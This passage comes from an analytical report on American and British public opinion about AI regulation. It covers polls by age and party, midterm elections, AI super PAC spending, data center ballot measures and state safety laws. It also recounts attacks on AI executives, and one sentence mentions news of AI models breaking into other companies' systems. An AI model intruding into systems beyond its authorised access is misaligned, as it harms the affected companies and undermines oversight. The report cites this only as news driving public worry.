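| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 64% | 67% | 70% |

Young adults are the most eager to take the companies' stock and keep out their data centers, but the least eager for disclosure and independent review. The AI Policy Institute similarly found that only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required government review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters, and that 74% wanted the off switch, compared with 86% of all voters.

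Young people are not the strongest supporters of safety rules, though they should be if anger at AI companies is the main source of support. Large majorities of them still support most of the rules, and they are at least as likely as older people to say the government has done too little. Older people may support the rules more because they worry more about weapons and runaway systems. Verasight found that 56% of those 65 and over were very concerned about uncontrollable AI, compared with 34% of those under 30. The stock question went to only half the sample, so its figures for each age group are rough. Comparing age groups also cannot show what the angriest people within each group want. A survey would have to measure anger and policy preferences in the same respondents to show that.

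The policies could work against each other, even if voters see them as a package. A public fund that owned half of OpenAI or Anthropic would make more money if those companies grew faster. Each citizen would have a financial reason to oppose a pause in AI development, and the government would be regulating companies whose profits its voters depended on. But if the fund's shares came with voting rights, the government could use them to demand better safety practices. Someone who supports both a wealth fund and a pause would eventually have to decide how much of the dividend to give up for the pause.

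Wanting public control of AI doesn't settle which policy should come first. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll for a group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters in both parties said that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. They could have meant a testing agency, a ban or direct payments. AI also ranked last among 13 issues that the 1,502 respondents said they cared about, so all three policies would have to compete with health care and the cost of living, and with one another.

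### What happens when the question includes a cost

Support for safety rules stays high even when poll questions mention the usual drawbacks. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% opposed it. But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so they would see a slowdown as another benefit of the rules.

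Losing to China is a more serious potential drawback of regulation. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages AI's risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. However, voters could choose the careful approach without supporting any particular rule, and the word "careful" makes that option sound good. The result is consistent with a February 2026 survey by Change Research, in which voters put safety rules ahead of the race with China, and with Verasight's finding that only 25% were very concerned about falling behind.

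Hearing about a policy's drawbacks seems to reduce support somewhat, based on AI Policy Institute questions that gave voters arguments on both sides. A bill requiring safety tests before release won by 71% to 13% after voters read that it might slow innovation and give the government too much control. Government testing for national security risks won by 59% to 23% against similar objections. Shared international standards won by 55% to 26% after voters read that China might continue without restrictions and that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies. The policies differed as well as the objections, so it is impossible to say how much of the lower support for international standards was due to the warning about China.

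Hardly any of these polls mention a downside that respondents would personally notice. Just Capital's August survey came closest, asking how serious a problem it would be if a pause caused an economic downturn. A stricter test would describe the same safety law to everyone but randomly vary the stated downside, for example none, a $10 increase in the monthly electricity bill, or the closure of a local employer. Arguments about costs reduced support for technology policies in Kuo and Gallego's European experiment, and they might do the same to American support for AI rules. Since 86% are in favor when no downside is mentioned, support could fall sharply and still be a majority.

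## Does the anger unite left and right or divide them?

Left and right share much of the anger at AI companies, and both support most safety rules, but they increasingly disagree about whether AI is moving too fast. In October 2026, Democrats were 23 points more likely than Republicans to say it is, up from 5 points in early June. Some voters may be following their party leaders, but the gap started to widen before President Trump rejected a slowdown in September.

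### Two versions of the complaint

On the left, the complaint is mainly about wealth and work. In October 2025, Bernie Sanders's staff on a Senate committee published a report called *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Its remedies included a 32-hour working week and a "robot tax" on companies that replace people with machines.

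Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, can sound much the same. In a September 2025 speech, he said AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and will "install a rich and powerful elite". But critics on the right also have complaints that money would not settle. They object to chatbots that come between children and their parents, and to machines that imitate friendship or love. Many have distrusted Silicon Valley for years because they think it censors conservatives. Some, like Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, are nationalists who see the companies as loyal to nobody.

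People on the left and right may object to different things about AI, but both could want rules against catastrophe. A Sanders supporter might accept a very powerful AI if workers owned a share of it, while a religious conservative might object to an AI companion for children even if its maker gave away all its profits. In 2025, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems. That same year, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

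Moral criticism seems to have the widest appeal. YouGov (2026) asked Americans about several statements on AI without naming the speakers. Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean won agreement from 83%, and people who dislike the pope agreed about as often as people who like him. Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

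Left and right can also share a resentment of billionaires but disagree about a particular one. In Britain, most Green and Reform supporters would rather rein in billionaires than support business, but Diffusion found that 44% of Reform voters had a favorable opinion of Elon Musk, compared with 3% of Green voters.

### What conservative voters want

The most detailed evidence on American conservatives comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank. Its January 2026 report covers almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in Michigan and five Republican states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. The institute had already warned publicly against preemption, meaning a federal law or order that stops states from making their own AI rules, so it had a stake in the results.

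About 80% of voters wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs due to AI. Support was strong among both Trump and Harris supporters. Voters were concerned about catastrophe as well as harm to families. 70% wanted major fines for an AI company if its system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Only 43% wanted such fines for bad study help. In most cases, support was slightly higher in the six states than nationwide.

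But fines punish a company after the damage, and a conservative who supports them may still oppose government testing before release. The result shows that these voters see rogue AI as a serious reason to punish companies, but it doesn't show which preventive rules they would accept.

In the institute's test of anonymous quotations, 60% of voters agreed with Pope Leo's statement about the moral duties of people who build AI, and 44% with Hawley's attack on a rich elite. Every statement in favor of the industry got less support. Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress got 38%, David Sacks's call to cut red tape 35%, and the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation 32%. These figures are for all voters, so Hawley's support could have come largely from Democrats.

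An experiment in the same survey better indicates how conservatives would act on their views. Each respondent heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Because the institute assigned the parties and positions at random, it could estimate the effect of each position.

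Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, and both Trump and Harris voters there disliked it. In Democratic states, however, Republican voters favored Republican candidates who supported preemption. A likely reason is that preemption takes power from state governments, which Republicans run in Utah and Democrats run in California. Some of the opposition to preemption may therefore have little to do with AI. The institute warns readers to take these answers "with a grain of salt", since people are not very good at predicting what would change their vote.

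### The gap over speed

In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix collected, 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI is moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Quinnipiac, which found the 77%, published no party figures for that question. The table gives party figures for the other four polls and for three earlier YouGov polls.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
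|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 points |
| Economist/YouGov | May 9–11 | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 points |
| Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 points |
| Economist/YouGov | July 25–27 | 68% | 65% | 56% | 12 points |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 points |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 76% | – | 54% | 22 points |
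| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 points |

Democrats were more worried in every poll, but a majority of Republicans agreed in all except the CBS one. AP-NORC, which published its results on October 8, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% not fast enough. It counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party, so it has no separate figure for them.

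The CBS question differed from the rest because it asked what companies *should* do. A Republican could think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones carry on. CBS also started interviewing only a few days after Trump rejected a slowdown.

YouGov's last three polls are the best guide to the trend in worry, which was 65% in early June, 63% in late July and 71% in October. Worry therefore probably grew after July, although the October poll covered only registered voters. YouGov also found 71% in early May, but its question then was slightly different, so that figure is a poor baseline for October's.

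### Agreement on the rules themselves

Other polling has found gaps of only two to six points between the parties on core safety measures. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support from both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed safety tests. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) also found that both Democrats and Republicans want more regulation. These results fit the finding from seven countries that being left-wing or right-wing makes no clear difference to whether people think AI needs regulation.

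The gaps between the parties are small partly because overall support is high. If the parties are the same size and 90% of people favor a rule, the gap cannot exceed 20 points, because even if every Democrat favors the rule, 80% of Republicans must favor it too. At 64% support, the gap could be as large as 72 points. Agree/disagree questions also reduce the gap, since people in both parties tend to say yes. The parties agree on safety rules, but the gap would probably be larger in a poll where people had to weigh the rules against a drawback.

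The risk of falling behind China is the drawback of regulation that divides left and right most clearly. In a Politico poll from September, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that respondents were split on whether to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind, and that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead. AP-NORC found, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), that most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

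*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement among local politicians. It surveyed about 500 elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected the same harms and benefits from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of regulating it. After the release of ChatGPT, support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap halved in a year, from 32 points to 16, so a party gap on AI can shrink quickly as well as grow.

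Voters agree on caution but are divided over who should enforce it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll asking who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

### Are voters following their leaders?

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many rely on elite cues, siding with politicians they trust and against those they don't. Once politicians on both sides repeat their positions often enough, a voter can guess which position to take from party membership alone.

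Party endorsements can strongly affect which policies people support. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a welfare proposal and told them which party supported it. Liberals backed a harsh policy when they thought Democrats did, and conservatives backed a generous one when they thought Republicans did. The students generally denied that the party had influenced them. Verasight's June poll offers weak evidence of the same effect for AI. Support for giving the public half of AI companies' stock was 5 points lower when the question named Sanders.

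Trump gave Republicans a fairly clear cue in September 2026 by rejecting calls for a slowdown in AI development. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to Hendrix. The *Washington Post* reported that Democrats then campaigned in the midterms against the administration's resistance to regulation. But Trump also said "we can put guardrails" on AI, so a loyal Republican could oppose a slowdown and support mandatory tests. That may help explain why the parties differ much more on the pace of development than on safety rules.

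YouGov's polls partly fit the theory that voters follow cues. Between early June and early October, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly rose by 11 points among Democrats and 15 among independents but fell by 7 among Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 5 points to 23. If each poll included about 450 people from each party, chance could change that gap by roughly 11 points, so chance alone doesn't explain the increase. Something seems to have kept Republicans from becoming more worried as others did.

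The timing fits the theory less well. Republican worry fell by 10 points between early June and late July, well before Trump's remarks, and then rose by 3 points by October. Since July, the gap has widened mainly because Democrats have become more worried. They may have been reacting to Trump or following their own leaders, but the news also changed, with AI models breaking into other companies' systems and AI executives calling for a slowdown. The gap has grown by 11 points since July, which is just about small enough to be chance. Registered voters follow politics more closely than other adults, which could have widened the October gap a little.

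Trump had given an earlier cue in December 2025, when he signed an executive order calling for a national AI policy that would be "minimally burdensome" to companies. The order assigned part of the drafting to Sacks, who invests in AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that also invests in AI, quickly sent Congress its own proposal. A Republican who thinks a rich elite is pushing AI on the country could easily see these ties as proof. Hawley and Bannon say much the same, so Republican voters hear two conflicting messages from their own side.

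Some evidence suggests that Republicans have not simply followed Trump in siding with the industry. Gallup found that they are still more likely than other Americans to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who do fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group. Sixty-seven percent of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, almost certainly including some Republicans. Republicans may therefore be getting angrier at AI companies while becoming less willing to slow them down.

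Which party holds power may affect public opinion as much as what its leaders say about AI. In a Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, Mahoning Matters reports. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats about AI in daily life in earlier Pew surveys, but the two were equally worried by 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 32% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on how well government works and 22% a negative one, compared with 17% and 37% of Democrats.

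If people worry less about AI when their own party is in charge, the gap over speed should shrink or even reverse under a Democratic president. Lasting polarization would take more, such as Republican leaders opposing safety tests as well as a slowdown. So far, voters do not agree on which party handles AI better. AP-NORC found that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI, while Rasmussen Reports' September poll, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, found a significant advantage for Democrats.

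### Does distrust send worried Britons to Reform?

In Britain, people leaving the governing Labour Party, mostly for Reform or the Greens, are more worried about AI than those who stay. Diffusion argues that their trust in government decides where they go. In its account, worried people who think the government can still act demand tougher rules and choose the Greens, while those who have given up on it choose Reform.

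Its main evidence is a table that lists, for four regions, the share of people who do not trust the government at all to control AI and the change in Reform's vote share since the 2024 election.

| Region | No trust at all | Change in Reform's share |
|---|---|---|
| East Midlands | 64% | +11 points |
| North East | 62% | +14 points |
| Scotland | 51% | +21 points |
| London | 34% | +7 points |

If distrust sends people to Reform, the party should have gained most where distrust is highest. Across the four regions, the correlation between distrust and Reform's gains is weakly positive, at about 0.35 on a scale from −1 to +1, but only because of London. Across the other three, it is about −0.99, meaning Reform gained less where distrust was higher.

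That does not prove the opposite theory. With only three regions, a correlation has to be stronger than 0.997 in either direction to be statistically significant, and with four it has to be stronger than 0.95. London is also unusual in many other ways, including how much its residents use and like AI. Diffusion labels the East Midlands "High Reform", but Reform and the Greens each gained 11 points there, and Reform gained more in most of the other regions Diffusion gives results for.

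Two of the six attitude groups in Diffusion don't fit the pattern that it says all six confirm. Diffusion uses the Pragmatic Sceptics, 40% of whom now intend to vote Green, as its clearest example of the trusting path. Yet only 10% of them trust the government to control AI, compared with 18% of all adults. Among the Alarmed Populists, 28% intend to vote Green and 25% Reform, although only 3% trust the government to control AI and the pattern would therefore have nearly all of them voting Reform.

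Diffusion answers that the Pragmatic Sceptics distrust the government but "still believe the system is fixable". This may well be true, but it is a different theory. Someone can have no trust in the present government and great faith in what a better one could do, and a question about trust in the government would not measure that faith.

Age and class are a simpler explanation. The Disengaged Traditionalists, 40% of whom intend to vote Reform, are mostly over 55, and nearly half are retired. The Pragmatic Sceptics are one of the two youngest groups, and 72% belong to the professional and white-collar classes. Older people and those with less education are more likely to vote Reform for reasons unrelated to AI, such as immigration.

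The regional changes also do not show where Reform's new voters came from. Some may have come from the Conservatives, who lost support in every region Diffusion lists, or from the roughly one in six people in the survey who did not vote in 2024 but now name a party. A better test would start with people who voted Labour in 2024 and are worried about AI. Diffusion could compare those who have moved to Reform with those of the same age and education who have moved to the Greens, to see which group trusts the government less.

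## Does the anger lead to protest, votes and new laws?

Anger at AI has led to local laws against data centers, but not to any binding national law against catastrophic AI risk. In November 2026, Americans voted to restrict data centers in almost every place where the question was on the ballot. Far fewer voters chose their members of Congress mainly because of AI. The safety laws that American states have passed came more from bargaining among politicians, experts and companies than from voters' anger.

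### How much AI matters to voters

Polls from the midterm elections of November 3 ranked AI anywhere from a major concern to the bottom of the list, depending on the question. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collected the first four results below. The last comes from Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal and is quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

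| Pollster | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in my vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot | Data centers should be a priority for Washington in 2027 | 10% |
| TrueDot | Data centers were the most important issue in my vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI drove my vote | 1% |

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) relies on the kind of majority that NBC found. But NBC's voters could call any number of issues important, and 90% called government corruption important, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran.

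TrueDot's experiment shows how much the wording matters. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an obvious interest in low numbers, but a sponsor can't easily distort the gap between two random halves of one sample. Lundry's convincing explanation is that people give an issue some credit unless the question lets them say it didn't matter.

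Pollsters without a stake in AI also found that voters put other issues first. In Gallup's survey, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). In Pew's, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important (Hartig, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

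AI has still risen quickly as an issue. In late 2024, American and European parties hardly mentioned it in their platforms or social media posts. In April 2026, Jasmine Sun wrote on jasmi.news that its salience was growing faster than that of any other issue. She gave no figure, and an issue that starts near zero can grow very fast and still rank near the bottom.

None of these polls measured the salience of catastrophic risk. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI. Catastrophe is only one of those harms, so it is probably less salient than data centers.

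How much voters care about an issue matters because legislators worry more about losing votes than about disagreeing with poll respondents. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 80% of them want mandatory safety tests. If 1% of voters decide on that issue alone, and they split the same way, the candidate who favors tests gains a lead of 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. If 10% decide on it, with support still at 80%, the lead is 6 points, enough to win many close races.

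The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for issues that few voters are watching. Companies usually get their way on these issues because they have the lobbyists and the technical knowledge that legislators depend on. A small group can overcome this advantage, as American gun owners have shown, but it needs organization as well as strong feelings.

### An experiment on political messages and petitions

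More political attention to AI would seem likely to turn worry into action. In the best experiment on the question, it did not. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. About 3,300 read no message. The rest read one of three statements by a fictitious politician:

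- **Optimistic.** AI and automation will raise productivity and create jobs, so the government should promote them.
- **Pessimistic.** They will destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, so the government should protect workers.
- **Balanced.** The future is uncertain, so the government should do both.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and why. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or refuse to sign any. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added to or subtracted from these figures.

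| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

The pessimistic statement made people want the government to act but did not make them more willing to act themselves. The other two statements made them slightly less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, but this is too broad, since the pessimistic statement did not reduce it. That statement is also the closest of the three to what a populist might say, which suggests that a campaign built on anger may fail to mobilize people but would not discourage them from acting.

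About 43% of participants said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company would not allow a link to the petitions until the end of the survey, so some people may have lost interest by then. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would still mean 6.8 million American signatures. But most Americans will never take a survey that gets them thinking about automation and then links to a petition.

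Of those who actually signed on the website, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one, so the signers were not especially radical. The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views instead of hardening them. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic.

Participants could also pick policies from a list of nine. Every statement, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on large technology companies, although the evidence for this was borderline. Reading anything political about AI may have been enough to do this. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted.

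The experiment has two large limits as evidence about AI safety. Its statements and petitions concerned jobs and the economy, not bioweapons or runaway systems. It also took place before the backlash of 2026, at a time when no party had made AI a major issue and there were few local fights to join. People might respond differently now that they can sign a petition against a nearby data center.

### Protests and violence

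The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centers in February 2026. Residents gathered enough signatures to force a public vote on all four rezonings, and in November about 80% voted to overturn them. The developer's deal had reportedly collapsed in the summer, but people still turned out to vote against it, according to Lundry.

Protests outside AI companies have drawn far fewer people than the Wilmington petition. In June 2025, a few dozen supporters of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI systems, demonstrated at Google DeepMind's London office. That September, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside DeepMind's. These protesters feared that AI could kill everyone, while the Wilmington residents had more ordinary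 reasons for signing their petition.

Some opponents of AI have turned to violence. In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and within days two other people shot at the door. Nobody was hurt. In Indiana, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a local councilman who had just approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson had told a public meeting that the project should create 300 jobs in three years, and the audience had booed.

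The attacks had no single cause. The note in Indiana was about a building. The 20-year-old accused of throwing the Molotov cocktail had joined a PauseAI chat group and written about human extinction, and had also called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were "almost nothing like you". He expressed both fear of catastrophe and contempt for an elite, but one case is little evidence of how often the two go together. Sun admits not knowing what motivated any of the attackers. Most people in AI safety, including some of Altman's harshest critics, condemned the attacks on him, but Sun found a different reaction on Instagram.

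No published study seems to have measured whether the violence changed support for AI regulation. The best available clue is the Annenberg survey, in which the same Americans happened to be interviewed shortly before and a few months after April. Their demand for AI regulation changed little. The attacks clearly did not cause support to collapse, but they could have reduced it by a few points while other news raised it.

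Research on other movements suggests that violence could help or hurt a cause. The political scientist Omar Wasow found that violent protests in the 1960s moved white voters toward Richard Nixon, while peaceful ones helped the civil rights movement. But in experiments on animal rights and climate change, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group's tactics, such as blocking traffic and damaging property, can increase support for a moderate group by making it look reasonable in comparison. An attempt to burn down someone's house is much more likely to discredit the whole cause, especially if the attacker belonged to the moderate group's online chat.

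### What the AI industry's money bought

Elections gave angry people a peaceful outlet, and the AI industry prepared for them early. The election money came mostly from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The $79 million came from two rival networks, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

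Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money does not go to elections. Voters who resent AI money in politics therefore had reason to resent both sides, including the one that favors safety rules.

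The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

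After that, the networks became cautious. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races, though Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI was. This is plausible, because an ad does little for a candidate if the opponent can attack its sponsor. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

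In South Carolina, the money became a campaign issue. Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million to support the opponent of Democrat Annie Andrews, and Andrews then called her opponent "Data Center Darline." The table gives the results of four close races, based on Sataua's figures from the morning after the election.

| Race | Candidate | Support from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future and an ally, $4.8 million | Lost by 4.4 points |
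| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost by 5.8 points |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won by 5.1 points |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer, Republican | Public First, $857,000 | Lost by 5.1 points |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First, $274,000 | Won by 6.6 points |

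The table does not support Public First's claim that the results were "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future's candidate won in Florida, the only race where the two networks opposed each other. A candidate's party explains the results better than their position on AI does, since three of the four Republicans lost in a very good year for Democrats.

Super PACs' spending totals and win rates can both mislead. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result. But about $170 million of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, which had its own aims. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows how the main crypto network could advertise a 92% success rate by backing candidates who were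 going to win anyway. The network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Whether data centers decided any races

Many journalists credited anger at data centers for Democratic victories. Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that it helped the party win control of Congress. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats took a hard line on data centers and won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held and where many data centers were being built. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. A Republican memo in August had reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

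These candidates also ran against high prices, corruption and an unpopular war, so a candidate who attacked data centers and won may have won because of the attack, despite it, or for unrelated reasons. Politicians evidently thought the issue would help, but their wins don't show that it did.

Exit polls are also weak evidence that the anger changes votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that opposition "benefited Democratic candidates" because most opponents of data centers voted for them. But most Republicans also opposed a local data center and still voted Republican. CBS found opposition among 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans. If equal numbers of each voted, and all of them voted for their own party, 58% of the opponents would have voted Democratic even if data centers changed nobody's vote.

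Climate Power, an advocacy group, publicized an exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Having the more popular position on an issue helps a party only if voters care enough about it to switch. A better test would compare places where a company had proposed a data center with similar places where no company had. If the Democratic vote rose more in the places with proposals, the issue probably made a difference.

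The anger in these elections also wasn't always about AI. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said their vote was affected by a sense that "politicians aren't listening" on data centers, while 23% mentioned the data centers themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought voters were "mad that they felt like the world was spinning faster" and out of their control. That feeling is close to populism, but very different from a demand for safety tests. Even so, Cygnal's respondents, whose votes AI barely influenced, named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

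### Forty-seven votes on data centers

Public anger had its clearest effect where people could vote on data centers directly. Lundry followed 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the measures and received 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across all 47. Ballotpedia, a political encyclopedia, counted the measures differently and reported that this side won 40 out of 41.

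Most of these places held a vote because somebody there already objected to a data center, so they are not a fair sample of the country. But polls also find majority opposition. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) describes a May 2026 Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed a local AI data center, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In CBS's exit poll, 76% of voters were opposed.

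The results varied with the type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on having data centers at all | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that never mentions data centers | 5 | 51% |

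The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required a company to post a bond before it could get a tax break for a very large data center. It passed with 87% of the vote.

Procedural rules did far worse than bans. The restrictive side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, where zoning was the only way to get a say over a planned data center, it passed with just 53% of the vote.

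This matters for AI safety because most safety rules, such as mandatory testing and incident reporting, are procedures. They are closer to Harwood's independent review than to a ban on a building that voters can picture. Five small votes are weak evidence, and a rule that covered any large industrial project may have worried farmers and factory owners who had no interest in AI. National polls also find that voters prefer safety standards to a ban on stronger AI. But poll respondents usually get a sentence explaining what a rule is for, while these voters got a technical text that didn't mention what they were angry about.

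The data center restrictions are the best example of anger leading to new laws, but they are not AI safety regulation. If bans spread widely enough, they might slow the development of the most powerful systems by making computing power scarcer, but no single town can do that or has reason to try.

### State safety laws

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) predicted that AI would follow a familiar cycle in which enthusiasts promote a new technology, problems accumulate, the public demands action, and politicians respond with rules. The data center votes fit this prediction well, but the first American laws on catastrophic AI risk came before most of the backlash.

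California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced systems to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report shaped SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Bores's bill, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

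Elite bargaining explains both laws better than public anger does. The important decisions were about thresholds, deadlines and fines, which hardly any voters followed. No security incident prompted either law. Public opinion probably helped, since governors could expect almost nobody to punish them for signing a popular bill. But most Americans already distrusted AI companies in 2024, and Newsom still vetoed the stricter version that year.

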